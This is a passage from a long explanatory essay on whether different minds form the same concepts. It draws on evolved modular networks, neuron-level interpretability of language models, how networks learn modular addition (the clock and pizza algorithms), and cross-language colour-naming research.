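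### Four reasons for doubt

A large network may have little spare room. One commenter on the sketch argued that training eventually uses up nearly all of it, because a network can always predict its data slightly better or memorise a few more examples. The four-voltage system would have no spare room if training also rewarded the pair for handling 1 and 2 correctly, because every voltage would then have to come out as it went in. The sender would need a different voltage for each input. There are 24 codes that do this, and exactly one receiver can undo each. H is zero for all 24, so the count gives no reason to expect one rather than another.

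The same commenter suggested a repair. A network uses only a small part of its knowledge for each input. While it processes a sentence about cooking, the weights that store the location of the Eiffel Tower can vary freely. If researchers counted the free settings separately for each input, they could look for weights that are free on some inputs but not others, and use the pattern to find the network's separate skills and facts. This seems a promising way to find parts in an existing network, but using it to predict which parts a network will form would take more work.

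*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a critical post, objects that the theory's exact results describe the limit of unlimited data with a fixed number of weights, and require unused weights to have no effect at all. If the second solution's loss were a² plus a hundred-millionth of b², its acceptable region would still look like a strip at a loss of 0.0001. With enough data to distinguish far smaller losses, the region would prove to be a long, thin ellipse, and λ would be 1 after all.

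Real networks often have no clear gap between what matters and what doesn't. We can break a weight matrix down into components of decreasing strength. In some language models, the strength of the i-th component falls roughly as i to the power −0.3 to −0.5, so the hundredth component is still between a tenth and a quarter as strong as the first. The post concludes that the theory's predictions fail in such cases, though it praises experiments that measure quantities like free energy directly. The interface sketch can still hold despite this criticism because it requires only a count of settings that are good enough, though the answer may then depend on the threshold we choose.

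A more basic objection comes from Lucius Bushnaq, who studies the insides of neural networks. He argued in a comment on *The Plan* that learning by small improvements almost never finds a large solution that is useful only when complete. A Bayesian learner avoids this limit because it in effect tries every setting of the weights on all the data. But Bushnaq expects real minds to learn by small improvements, because that takes much less computation. If a solution requires 1,000 switches to be in the right positions, and nothing improves until all of them are right, a learner may need about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts, which no physical process could make. If each correct group of ten brings a small improvement, the learner needs about 100 × 2¹⁰ attempts, or roughly 100,000.

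Some tasks lack such intermediate steps. In one, a network must determine whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd number of ones, and a learner that has found all but one of the relevant bits still does no better than chance. The number of steps standard training needs grows exponentially with the size of the subset. Bushnaq concludes that how long a solution takes to learn depends mostly on the width of the paths leading to it through parameter space, and much less on how much of that space the solution occupies.

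The twelve codes are equally good, so a learner of this kind might settle on a different one in each run. If the receiver happens to start by treating 2 as "yes", the sender can improve by sending 2 for "yes", and nothing later in training favours a switch. The history of each run would then determine its code. Where tasks have several good solutions that make different distinctions, history could also determine which distinctions a mind makes, which would support the divergent reading.

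The commenter on *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* who thought interfaces too rigid to match human concepts added that a mind can divide the same model of the world in several ways. Someone might treat a bottle's cap and body as two things when sorting recycling and as one when packing lunches. Fixed wiring allows this if the wire carries the positions of both cap and body, because later components can then treat them separately or together. But the grouping then happens in those later components, so a complete description of the signal on the wire would not reveal it.

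### When do optimised systems form separate parts?

The sketch also assumes two components. An engineer drew the boundary before training, much as Alice and Bob had to agree on X₁ and X₂. In a network where every part connects to every other, there may be no natural place to look for an interface. Another reader of Wentworth's post compared this to a tangled computer program in which each function does ten unrelated jobs. Such a program can produce the same output as a tidy one, so selecting only for good output gives no obvious reason to expect a tidy program.

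In 2026 Wentworth described one condition under which parts should separate. He noted that many natural objects have parts that share something, as when the parts of a pencil all turn together or the water in a cup has the same composition throughout. Systems optimised by evolution or training can also develop parts of sharply different types, depending on how the parts trade off one useful output against another.

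Suppose a plant has two parts, and each can divide its effort between holding the plant up and catching sunlight. If returns diminish, so that a share x of a part's effort yields √x, two parts that split their effort evenly produce a total of 1.41 units of support and 1.41 units of energy. Two specialists, one for each task, produce 1 unit of each. If returns increase, so that a share x yields x², the specialists produce the same amount, but the mixed parts produce a total of only half a unit of each. In this second case, the curve showing the combinations of support and energy one part can produce is *convex*, meaning it bends in towards zero. Specialists do better whenever the curve has this shape.

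Wentworth's examples are trees, which have wood for support and leaves for energy with little in between, and grass, whose blades do both jobs. He expects neural networks to contain their own equivalents of wood and leaves. The argument also fits a bottle. The cap seals and the body holds the drink, so people who handle bottles have a reason to treat the cap as a part. They have no such reason to divide the body into left and right halves, which do the same job. But the argument applies only if the trade-off is convex, and nobody has yet shown for which tasks, or at which stages of training, this is true of the groups of weights inside a network. Specialisation, which concerns what parts do, also differs from *modularity*, which means that a network has clusters of units with many connections inside each cluster and few between them.

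### Networks that evolved modules, and networks that didn't

Experiments on modularity have an advantage over those on specialisation, because researchers can evolve small networks from scratch while changing one condition at a time. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon published the best-known early results in 2005. In one experiment, networks received input from a "retina" of eight pixels and had to recognise certain patterns, called objects, on its left and right sides. The goal alternated between reporting whether both sides contained an object and reporting whether at least one side did. The two goals share their subproblems and differ only in how they combine the answers.

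Networks that faced a single fixed goal became tangled. Under the alternating goals, separate modules emerged for the left and right sides, and evolution was faster. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), a review, adds that random changes of goal did not produce modules and that modularity declined once the goals stopped varying. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009), by Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, obtained the main effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* looked for the effect in nature by comparing bacteria from different habitats. Those whose environments change more often tend to have more modular metabolisms.

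The effect may be fragile. A group that repeated the retina experiment in 2022 got tangled networks under both fixed and alternating goals, across a wide range of mutation rates and population sizes, although it used a simpler rule for choosing parents. The group suspected that alternating between the same two goals can favour a tangled network that happens to be good at switching between them.

Whether modules form also depends on how mutations work. In *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, the same modular goals led to modular networks when each mutation multiplied the strength of a connection by a random number, but not when it added a random number. Multiplication tends to keep weak connections weak, so modules stay separate. If a connection has a strength of 0.01, a mutation that changes it by a tenth of its value leaves it almost at zero,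 while a mutation that adds 0.1 makes it eleven times as strong.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested a different explanation. Real connections take material, energy and space, so selection against long wiring might produce modules even if the goal never changed. They evolved networks for 25,000 generations on the retina task, with the fixed goal of reporting whether there were objects on both sides. In 50 runs, they selected networks only for performance. In another 50, they also selected for a smaller sum of squared connection lengths, but applied this second criterion only a quarter of the time.

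They measured modularity with a score called Q, which is the share of connections that fall inside modules minus the share expected by chance. In a network with two equal modules, the share expected by chance is about 50 per cent, so a Q of 0.42 means that about 92 per cent of connections fall inside modules.

| | Performance only | Performance and wiring cost |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with the left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
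| Typical share of patterns judged correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

The last two rows compare networks that had already mastered their first goal. To understand the result, Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at every combination of wiring cost and modularity. They found perfect networks at almost every combination, including at low modularity, which explains why performance alone didn't lead to modules. But nearly all the perfect networks with the lowest wiring costs were modular.

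This is close to the experiment needed to separate the mind's contribution from the world's. The retina, the patterns and the goal were the same in both sets of runs, and the network differed only in a limit on its wiring. That limit determined whether the network treated left and right as separate things. The task also had a large influence on where the divisions fell. When the task was to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on, which needs information from the whole retina, the limit still raised modularity, but to a lower level.

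The result gives the convergent reading only partial support. In 44 per cent of the runs with a wiring cost, the left and right inputs did not end up in separate modules, although every run had the same task and pressures. Modules might also have reflected the layout of the retina, since short wires connect neighbouring pixels. Clune and colleagues checked this by scattering the inputs at random, and Q fell only to 0.35, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

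Later work has mostly confirmed the effect of wiring costs. *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022), a review, reports that a heavier penalty on connections also made the communication networks on computer chips more modular. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that a connection cost leads networks to arrange their modules in levels when the task has levels. Without the cost, no hierarchy evolved, even on those tasks.

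Biologists have also found that modules can evolve without penalties on connections or alternating goals. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, required gene networks to keep an old pattern of activity in one condition while acquiring a new one in another, as the cells of different organs must. Modules let a network change one pattern without disrupting the other. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* found the same effect, and found it to be stronger in networks with fewer connections. But in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, which simulated hosts and parasites evolving against each other, the networks' targets alternated and modularity did not increase for any combination of parameters, even when only half of the genes' targets alternated. Modules can therefore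 form under several kinds of pressure, but none of these pressures produces them in every kind of network.

A theory from neuroscience makes the role of the data more exact. In *Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations Depends on Task Variable Range Independence*, Dorrell and colleagues argue that whether neurons specialise depends on whether the quantities in a task range independently, which roughly means that an extreme value of one can occur with any value of the other. On the retina, every left pattern appears with every right pattern, so the condition holds. The positions of the left and right halves of a bottle are far from meeting it, because when one half is at the far end of the table, so is the other. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a network to use separate neurons for each half. This explanation assumes that the bottle is rigid and that the network has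 to economise.

### Neurons with one main job

The evolved networks had at most a few dozen units. In large language models, researchers have looked for parts at the level of single neurons. Each neuron computes one number and, depending on the result, adds a fixed pattern to the *residual stream*, a shared channel that all later layers read. A neuron's contribution is therefore a signal across an interface, and researchers can ask what it stands for.

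For years, the usual answer was that most neurons don't represent anything in particular. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts because those concepts rarely occur together. If that were generally true, neurons would group things almost arbitrarily, and we could learn little about the world or the task from those groupings.

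Several findings now suggest that neurons mix unrelated concepts less than they seem to. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that descriptions of a model's computations in terms of neurons can be as short as those in terms of *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that researchers train to untangle the concepts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs. Cammarata argues that most apparent mixtures arise as a neuron's job spreads to related cases. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which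 doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata also trained image networks across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small network had one neuron for cars in general, while larger ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car. This differs from the superposition account, which predicts that a small network will combine unrelated things. The limit on the mind therefore changed its concepts by making them coarser. Similarly, an observer who can't tell two isotopes apart still counts the same atoms.

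Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two have almost nothing in common except the name, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", so it has a single function. This grouping is useful to a system whose task is to predict words, but it would be of little use to a mind that dealt with software and apostles directly.

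In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles, and that whether a neuron fits that description can depend on what we count as a single concept. They studied a model that sends each word to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92 per cent of the neuron activity in those experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

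inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent across the Gemma 3 family, but the number needed for each word or piece of a word rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In two models with experts, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the model had already sorted the text. None of this tests the 90 per cent estimate, which is about what neurons do and not how many a model needs. It does mean that even if every neuron has one job, a single thought of the model's may involve hundreds of thousands of them.

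Researchers also look for concepts outside individual neurons. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that a model probably packs concepts together in the residual stream, where space is scarcer, even if it doesn't do so in its neurons. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes concepts that form curved shapes in a model's activity, such as a loop for the days of the week and a smooth surface for colours. A neuron may respond to one part of the loop, but the whole arrangement represents the fact that Sunday is next to Monday.

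What a signal stands for also depends on what receives it. On the four-voltage wire, 3 means "yes" only if the receiver treats it that way. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) added one pattern to a language model's activity at different strengths and made the model perform four different tasks. Two other patterns each produced their own task, but their sum produced a third, unrelated one. Hewitt searched for these patterns deliberately, so they may be rare in normal operation. But they show that a researcher can find an internal part and know what activates it without knowing how the rest of the network will respond to it.

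A neuron in an image model that responds only to bottles could still fall short of a concept of a bottle. It might respond just as strongly to a picture showing only the left half of a bottle, since half a bottle is excellent evidence that a bottle is there. The neuron would then detect that a bottle is present without marking off which matter belongs to it. A person who has the concept can also track one bottle over time and expects its two halves to move together. To find this kind of concept in a network, researchers would have to show that the network uses some part to predict how the whole bottle moves, and that the prediction fails when they switch that part off.

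## Modular addition: one task learned by different networks

It helps to know everything about the world a network learned from when working out what the network uses its parts for. Arithmetic on a clock face is simple enough to know that completely, whereas photographs of bottles are not. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so on a clock 10 + 3 = 1. This is *modular addition*: adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by the number of hours. A clock with 59 hours allows 59 × 59 = 3,481 sums, which are the network's entire world. Researchers can train networks of different designs on the same sums, so any difference in what they learn must come from the networks themselves, including their random starting weights.

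### How numbers end up on circles

The network receives each number as an arbitrary label, so nothing in the label for 5 indicates that 5 comes after 4. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, adds numbers on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30 per cent of the sums. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest. It got nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training sums.

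By then the network had placed the numbers on several circles, which turns adding numbers into adding angles. On a circle of *frequency* k, each step from one number to the next covers k/113 of a full turn. The network relied on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five, the network did no better than chance, but removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

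The frequency determines which numbers lie close together. At frequency 1, the numbers go round the circle in their ordinary order. At frequency 14, adding 8 moves a number 112/113 of a turn, almost back to where it began, so numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours. At frequency 35, numbers that differ by 42 are neighbours.

A standard theory of networks that sort inputs into classes predicts a different layout. Training should push the possible answers as far apart as it can, with every pair at the same distance. All numbers would then be equally alike, as all things are in the ugly duckling theorem. For a clock with 97 hours, this layout needs 96 dimensions, but Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) found in *Beyond Neural Collapse* that their networks used only two.

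They explain the circle by *weight decay*, a common training rule that keeps shrinking a network's weights. Spreading the answers over 96 dimensions reduces the error by a limited amount, however many hours the clock has, but the extra weight penalty grows in proportion to the number of hours. By this calculation, the circle is the better solution when weight decay exceeds a threshold, which is lower for bigger clocks, and the 96 dimensions are better below it. A circle is sufficient because of a symmetry in the world, where adding 1 is the same rotation wherever one starts, but the pressure to keep weights small comes from the learner.

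Chance also affects which frequencies a network learns. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, traced each neuron's frequency to its random starting weights. Several frequencies compete within a neuron, and the one that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output grows fastest. In a network with 512 neurons and a clock of only 23 hours, each of the 11 possible frequencies became dominant in some neurons. A network that keeps only five of 56 frequencies can keep a different five if its starting weights are different, much as the sender and receiver could settle on any of several equally good codes.

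### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that a network's design can also change how it adds. They trained transformers to add on a 59-hour clock and varied the *attention* layer, which combines information from the two numbers. Normally, this layer uses the numbers themselves to calculate how much weight to give each one. In the altered version, the weights were always one, so the layer could only add the information from the two numbers together.

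A 12-hour clock is enough to show the two methods they described. If 12 is at 0° and each hour is 30° further round, then 2 is at 60° and 4 is at 120°. Each number's position consists of the cosine and sine of its angle. The *clock* method multiplies these coordinates to add the angles:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 2 + 4, this gives −0.25 − 0.75 = −1 and −0.43 + 0.43 = 0. The point (−1, 0) is at 180°, which is the position of 6.

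The *pizza* method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 2 and 4, this midpoint is (0, 0.87), at an angle of 90°. Doubling the angle gives 180°, which is 6 again. For 10 and 8, the midpoint is at 270°, which doubles to 540°, the same direction as 180°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 6 lie on one line through the centre, and the network has to find which answer's line is nearest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

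This method needs no multiplication of one input by the other. A network can double an angle θ approximately by using absolute values, which its ordinary neurons compute easily:

|cos θ| − |sin θ| ≈ cos 2θ

At 90°, for example, both sides equal −1.

The pizza method fails for 10 + 4. The two numbers are directly opposite each other on the clock, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The midpoints of 9 and 3 and of 11 and 5 are also at the centre, so the method can't distinguish these three sums, which have different answers. In general, the midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos((A − B)/2)|, so the signal gets weaker as the numbers get further apart on the circle.

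Using several frequencies helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close on another. At frequency 2, both 10 and 4 land at 240°, which narrows the answer to 2 or 8. No other frequency can distinguish between those two on a 12-hour clock, but this problem doesn't arise when the number of hours is odd, because no two numbers are then exactly opposite. On a 59-hour clock, the midpoint of two numbers 29 apart is only 0.03 from the centre at frequency 1, but it is almost on the rim at frequency 2. A constant-attention network tested by Zhong and colleagues got 32.8 per cent of sums right when they left it only one of its circles, and 91.4 per cent with three.

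They used two main measures to tell the methods apart. *Gradient symmetry* measures how similarly the score for an answer responds to a small change in each number's position. It should be close to 100 per cent for the pizza method, which treats both numbers alike, but lower for the clock method, where the effect of changing one number depends on the other. *Distance irrelevance* runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the score for the correct answer doesn't depend on how far apart the numbers are. The table compares a typical network of each kind.

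| | Constant attention | Normal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The pizza formula also explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores for single circles, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula.

Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with mixtures of constant and normal attention. Those with mostly constant attention tended to use the pizza method and those with mostly normal attention the clock method, with a sharp transition in between. Wider networks switched to the clock method only at a higher share of normal attention. The researchers suggest that extra width improves the other layers more than it improves attention.

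If this is right, one component of the learner determines how it adds, even though the world stays the same. That would be strong evidence for the divergent reading. But many of the networks used neither method in a recognisable form. By a strict test, only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks placed the numbers on circles, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

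### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, replied that all these networks use versions of one algorithm. They studied both kinds of transformer as well as plain networks without attention, with one to four layers and many training settings. In the first layer, nearly every neuron received the sum of two waves, one for each input number:

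cos(2πfa/n + φ) + cos(2πfb/n + ψ)

Here a and b are the input numbers, n is the number of hours, f is the frequency, and φ and ψ are the *phases*, which set where each wave peaks. When the researchers replaced the neurons of plain networks with fitted waves of this kind, the networks still got every sum right. In transformers, the later layers also needed waves in a + b, the quantity that the clock method computes.

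A neuron with a frequency of 14 on a 113-hour clock responds most strongly to a particular number and to numbers a few steps of 8 away from it. The grouping is exact if the frequency divides the number of hours. With 66 hours and a frequency of 11, for example, a neuron's response depends only on a number's remainder after division by 6.

McCracken and colleagues compare this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The networks do something similar with overlapping groups instead of exact remainders. Each frequency gives some answers higher scores than others, and only the correct answer scores well at every frequency.

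The paper also proves that a network needs only a few frequencies. Suppose the frequencies are chosen at random, and we want a 90 per cent chance that the correct answer beats every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score. The formula gives five frequencies for a 59-hour clock and seven for a 590-hour clock. In trained networks, both plain networks and the two kinds of transformer, the number of frequencies also grew slowly, with the logarithm of the clock's size.

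This is good evidence for a shared strategy but is compatible with much of what Zhong and colleagues found. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a graph search, which programmers can implement with different data structures. They accept that clock and pizza circuits could compute the same features in very different ways.

They also found that a one-layer plain network that receives the raw labels uses every possible frequency (29 on a 59-hour clock). Adding either another layer or a stage in which the network learns its own positions for the numbers reduces this to a handful, for reasons they could not explain.

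### One shape at a lower level

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) made the stronger claim that the two kinds of transformer also arrange their internal activity in the same way, and that the clock method as Zhong and colleagues described it doesn't arise naturally.

The argument starts from the sum of two waves. If the two phases are equal in every neuron at a given frequency, the activity across all pairs of numbers forms a flat disc, as the midpoints do in the pizza method. If the phases vary independently, the activity forms a *torus*, the surface of a doughnut, which preserves the positions of both numbers. Neither case produces the clock method's circle in the first layer.

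The researchers tested this in three ways. They first downloaded networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the inputs to the first-layer neurons at a single frequency. In both the supposed clock network and the supposed pizza network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the points formed a disc.

They then trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. In both kinds of transformer, the two numbers were usually equal or nearly equal, which indicates that the phases nearly match. On a measure of distance between distributions, the two kinds of transformer differed from each other by about 0.02 to 0.03, while each differed by about 0.17 to 0.21 from a plain network that receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together.

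Finally, they used a method that counts holes in a cloud of points. A disc has no holes, a circle has one, and a torus has two separate loops and a hollow interior. Both kinds of transformer mostly had discs in the first layer and discs or circles in later layers. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues conclude in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* that both designs contain both methods, with pizza-like neurons early on and clock-like combinations later.

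However, the measurements in the manifolds paper show that attention makes some difference. The two kinds of transformer differed substantially in gradient symmetry, by 0.775 on the same type of distance measure, although the results for individual networks overlapped. A few first-layer neurons in networks with normal attention also responded directly to a + b, as the clock method would require. Changing the attention therefore seems to alter how much each network relies on multiplication, but it doesn't produce two unrelated algorithms.

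The plain network that receives its numbers side by side forms a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the torus and the disc as the same family of shapes, because adding the coordinates of the two numbers flattens the torus into the disc. But flattening loses information, so a point on the disc isn't enough to work out the point on the torus. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs (10, 4) and (9, 3) are different points on the torus, but both are at the centre of the disc. The torus also distinguishes 2 + 4 from 4 + 2, which the disc doesn't. At this level, the designs group situations differently.

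### Choosing a level of comparison

McCracken and colleagues explain how the disagreement arose using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the method it uses and how its physical parts carry out that method. Any two networks that get every sum right solve the same problem, so we can't tell from that whether their concepts converge. If we compare every weight, even two networks of the same design will differ. The useful comparisons are between these two levels, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of networks.

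Suppose one network uses only frequency 14 on a 113-hour clock and another uses only frequency 35. Each circle has a separate place for every number, so a number's position on one circle determines its position on the other, and the two representations contain the same information. But no rotation or stretching turns one circle into the other, so a similarity measure that allows only those changes would show no similarity between them. If we rename the numbers so that both circles have frequency 1, as McCracken and colleagues do when comparing neurons, the circles look identical.

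Renaming can also reveal hidden structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies modular multiplication, for which earlier researchers had found no small set of frequencies. With remainders after division by 7, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then return to 1. If the numbers are arranged around a circle in that order, multiplying by 3 always moves one step. Since 2 is two steps from 1 and 6 is three steps from 1, their product is five steps from 1, at 5, which is the correct remainder of 12. A network can therefore have a simple circular representation that researchers miss because they list the numbers in the usual order. The paper still describes the clock and the pizza as two algorithms, even though it credits the 2025 work with unifying them.

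The right level of description also depends on what we want to predict. *Attacking the Representation Manifold*, a 2026 conference paper, looked for small input changes that make networks give wrong answers. Changes that caused errors in one network were more likely to cause errors in another if the two used overlapping frequencies. The shared abstract algorithm is therefore too coarse a description for predicting whether two networks will make the same mistakes.

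In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) count two explanations of how a network works as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They argue that equivalence must be defined relative to a chosen level of detail. To test the idea, they built transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six solutions sorted the list and two counted its entries. They made 100 variants of each solution and scored how hard it was to tell the solutions apart from their internal activity, with 1 meaning indistinguishable. Different sorting solutions averaged 0.43 against each other but only 0.01 against counting solutions. Two networks can therefore share a method to some degree without sharing every step.

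The same choice arises for the bottle. One mind might track the whole bottle as a single body, while another tracks its left and right halves separately and has a rule that keeps them together. Both would correctly predict where the bottle goes when someone pushes it. Both minds have the concept of a bottle if having it means making those predictions, but only the first has it if that means using one reusable unit for the whole bottle.

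## Colour categories: eyes, surroundings and the need to communicate

Whether two minds group things alike can depend on the level at which we compare them. With colour, researchers can fix that level in advance by asking which samples people call by the same name. Colour is also a hard case for the view that categories follow the structure of the environment, because green shades gradually into blue, with no gap like the one between two bottles. Yet colour words follow a pattern across languages. Researchers can separately study which colours human eyes distinguish, which colours surround people and which colours they need to talk about.

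### A survey of 110 languages

In 1969 the anthropologist Brent Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay compared colour words in 20 languages. They concluded that all basic colour words draw on eleven universal categories, and that languages acquire words for these categories in a partly fixed order. Critics objected that Berlin and Kay had questioned only one speaker of some languages, and that all the speakers also knew English.

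The World Color Survey, which began in 1976, was a much larger test. As Kay and Cook describe in *World Color Survey* (2015), fieldworkers questioned an average of 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages from 45 families. Of the 330 coloured chips they used, 320 covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, each at the highest saturation available, and the other ten ran from white through grey to black. Fieldworkers showed each speaker the chips one at a time, in a fixed scrambled order, and asked for a short name for each. They then laid out the whole set and asked for the best example of each basic colour word.

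Colour vocabularies vary, but within narrow limits. A language with two main colour words usually has one for white, red and yellow and another for black, green and blue. *What we talk about when we talk about colors* (Twomey, Roberts and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Vagla and Martu-Wangka, unrelated languages whose speakers live nearly 14,000 kilometres apart. Both have six basic colour words and divide colour chips among them in much the same way. Other languages put the boundaries elsewhere. In Zuni, for instance, the word for yellow also covers orange.

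One critic, John Lucy, argued that the pattern came from the investigators, who decided which colour each foreign word would count as. Kay and Terry Regier answered with a statistical test. For every word in the survey, they calculated the average position of the chips it named. They then shifted each language's whole naming pattern round the circle of hues by a random amount, which moved the categories without changing their number. They simulated 1,000 surveys this way, and the average positions never clustered as tightly as in the real survey.

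The test shows a tendency, but a few languages depart from it. Speakers of the same language also differ over the best examples by more than languages differ on average. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* (Lindsey, Brown and colleagues, 2016) describes hunter-gatherers in Tanzania who left many colour chips unnamed and agreed on names for few of the rest. The familiar categories appeared only when the researchers analysed how individual speakers used their words. An explanation therefore has to cover both where the categories lie and why some communities agree on them more than others.

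### The eye

The human eye has three kinds of cone cell, responding mainly to long, medium and short wavelengths. Early stages of the visual system compare the long-wavelength signal with the medium one, and the short-wavelength signal with the other two combined. *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming* (2011) links the first comparison to the broad division between warm and cool colours. But neither comparison lines up with red, yellow, green and blue, the four hues that most people regard as pure. A pure yellow seems to contain no other hue, while a person can see orange as a mixture of red and yellow.

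Philipona and O'Regan (2006), in *Color naming, unique hues, and hue cancellation predicted from singularities*, looked for the source of these special hues in how surfaces change the light that reaches the cones. Let **u** be the three cone responses to the light falling on a surface, and **v** the three responses to the light coming off it. For natural light, they found that a single 3 × 3 table of numbers A describes each surface very accurately:

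**v** = A**u**

For most surfaces, A scales the signal by a different factor along each of three directions. If the factors are 0.6, 0.05 and 0.05, almost any change in the lighting reaches the eye as a change along one direction, so the surface behaves unusually simply. Philipona and O'Regan found that the chips with the simplest behaviour were largely the ones that people in the World Color Survey most often singled out by name.

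Johnson and Wright, in *Reply to Philipona and O'Regan*, objected that the measure of simplicity was faulty and that the comparison with the survey lacked proper quantitative analysis. It is also unclear whether the explanation is about the eye, since A depends on the surface and the lighting too. Witzel, Cinotti and O'Regan (2015), in *What determines the relationship between color naming, unique hues, and sensory singularities*, varied the receptors, surfaces and lighting. The match held under many kinds of light, and even with receptors quite unlike human cones, but it depended heavily on how the surfaces reflect light, which suggests that the explanation rests mostly on the world rather than the senses.

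Infants provide a different test of what vision contributes, because they have no colour words. Skelton and colleagues (2017) studied infants aged four to six months, and *Infants look longer at colours that adults like* describes their method. Each infant saw one hue repeatedly and then a new one. Infants look longer at what seems new, so those who look no longer at the second hue are probably treating it like the first. Separate groups saw 13 pairs drawn from 14 hues, all equally light. The infants distinguished red, yellow, green, blue and purple. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* notes that pink was not among them, and that adults show no heightened sensitivity at the boundary between pink and purple either.

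Kuriki, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Cortical Representation of Color Categories in Prelingual Infants*, measured blood flow in the brains of infants aged five to seven months. Activity in areas towards the sides and back of the brain rose more when a colour alternated between green and blue than when it alternated between two greens that differed by the same amount. Many languages have one word for both green and blue, so children who learn those languages don't learn separate words for two categories that infants can tell apart.

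These results fit Quine's view that people start life with a sense of which qualities are alike, but infants of this age have already had months to learn from their surroundings. Macaques encode colour as people do, so they should have the same categories if that encoding produces them. But *The origin of color categories* (Garside, Chang and colleagues, 2024) found no categories that its macaques shared. One monkey had a category of its own, which suggests that the ability to form colour categories is innate even if the categories are not. Garside and colleagues conclude that shared categories require something like language. This is hard to reconcile with the infants' categories, since infants have no language either, unless later stages of colour processing differ in human brains or the infants had learned from homes full of brightly coloured things.

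### The colours of the surroundings

In *Computing Color Categories from Statistics of Natural Images* (2001), Yendrikhovskij proposed that colour categories reflect which colours people see most. He grouped the colours of 630 natural images using a standard method, *k-means clustering*. The method starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each colour to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its colours, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The groups broadly matched the categories found in studies of language, but later researchers struggled to reproduce the result.

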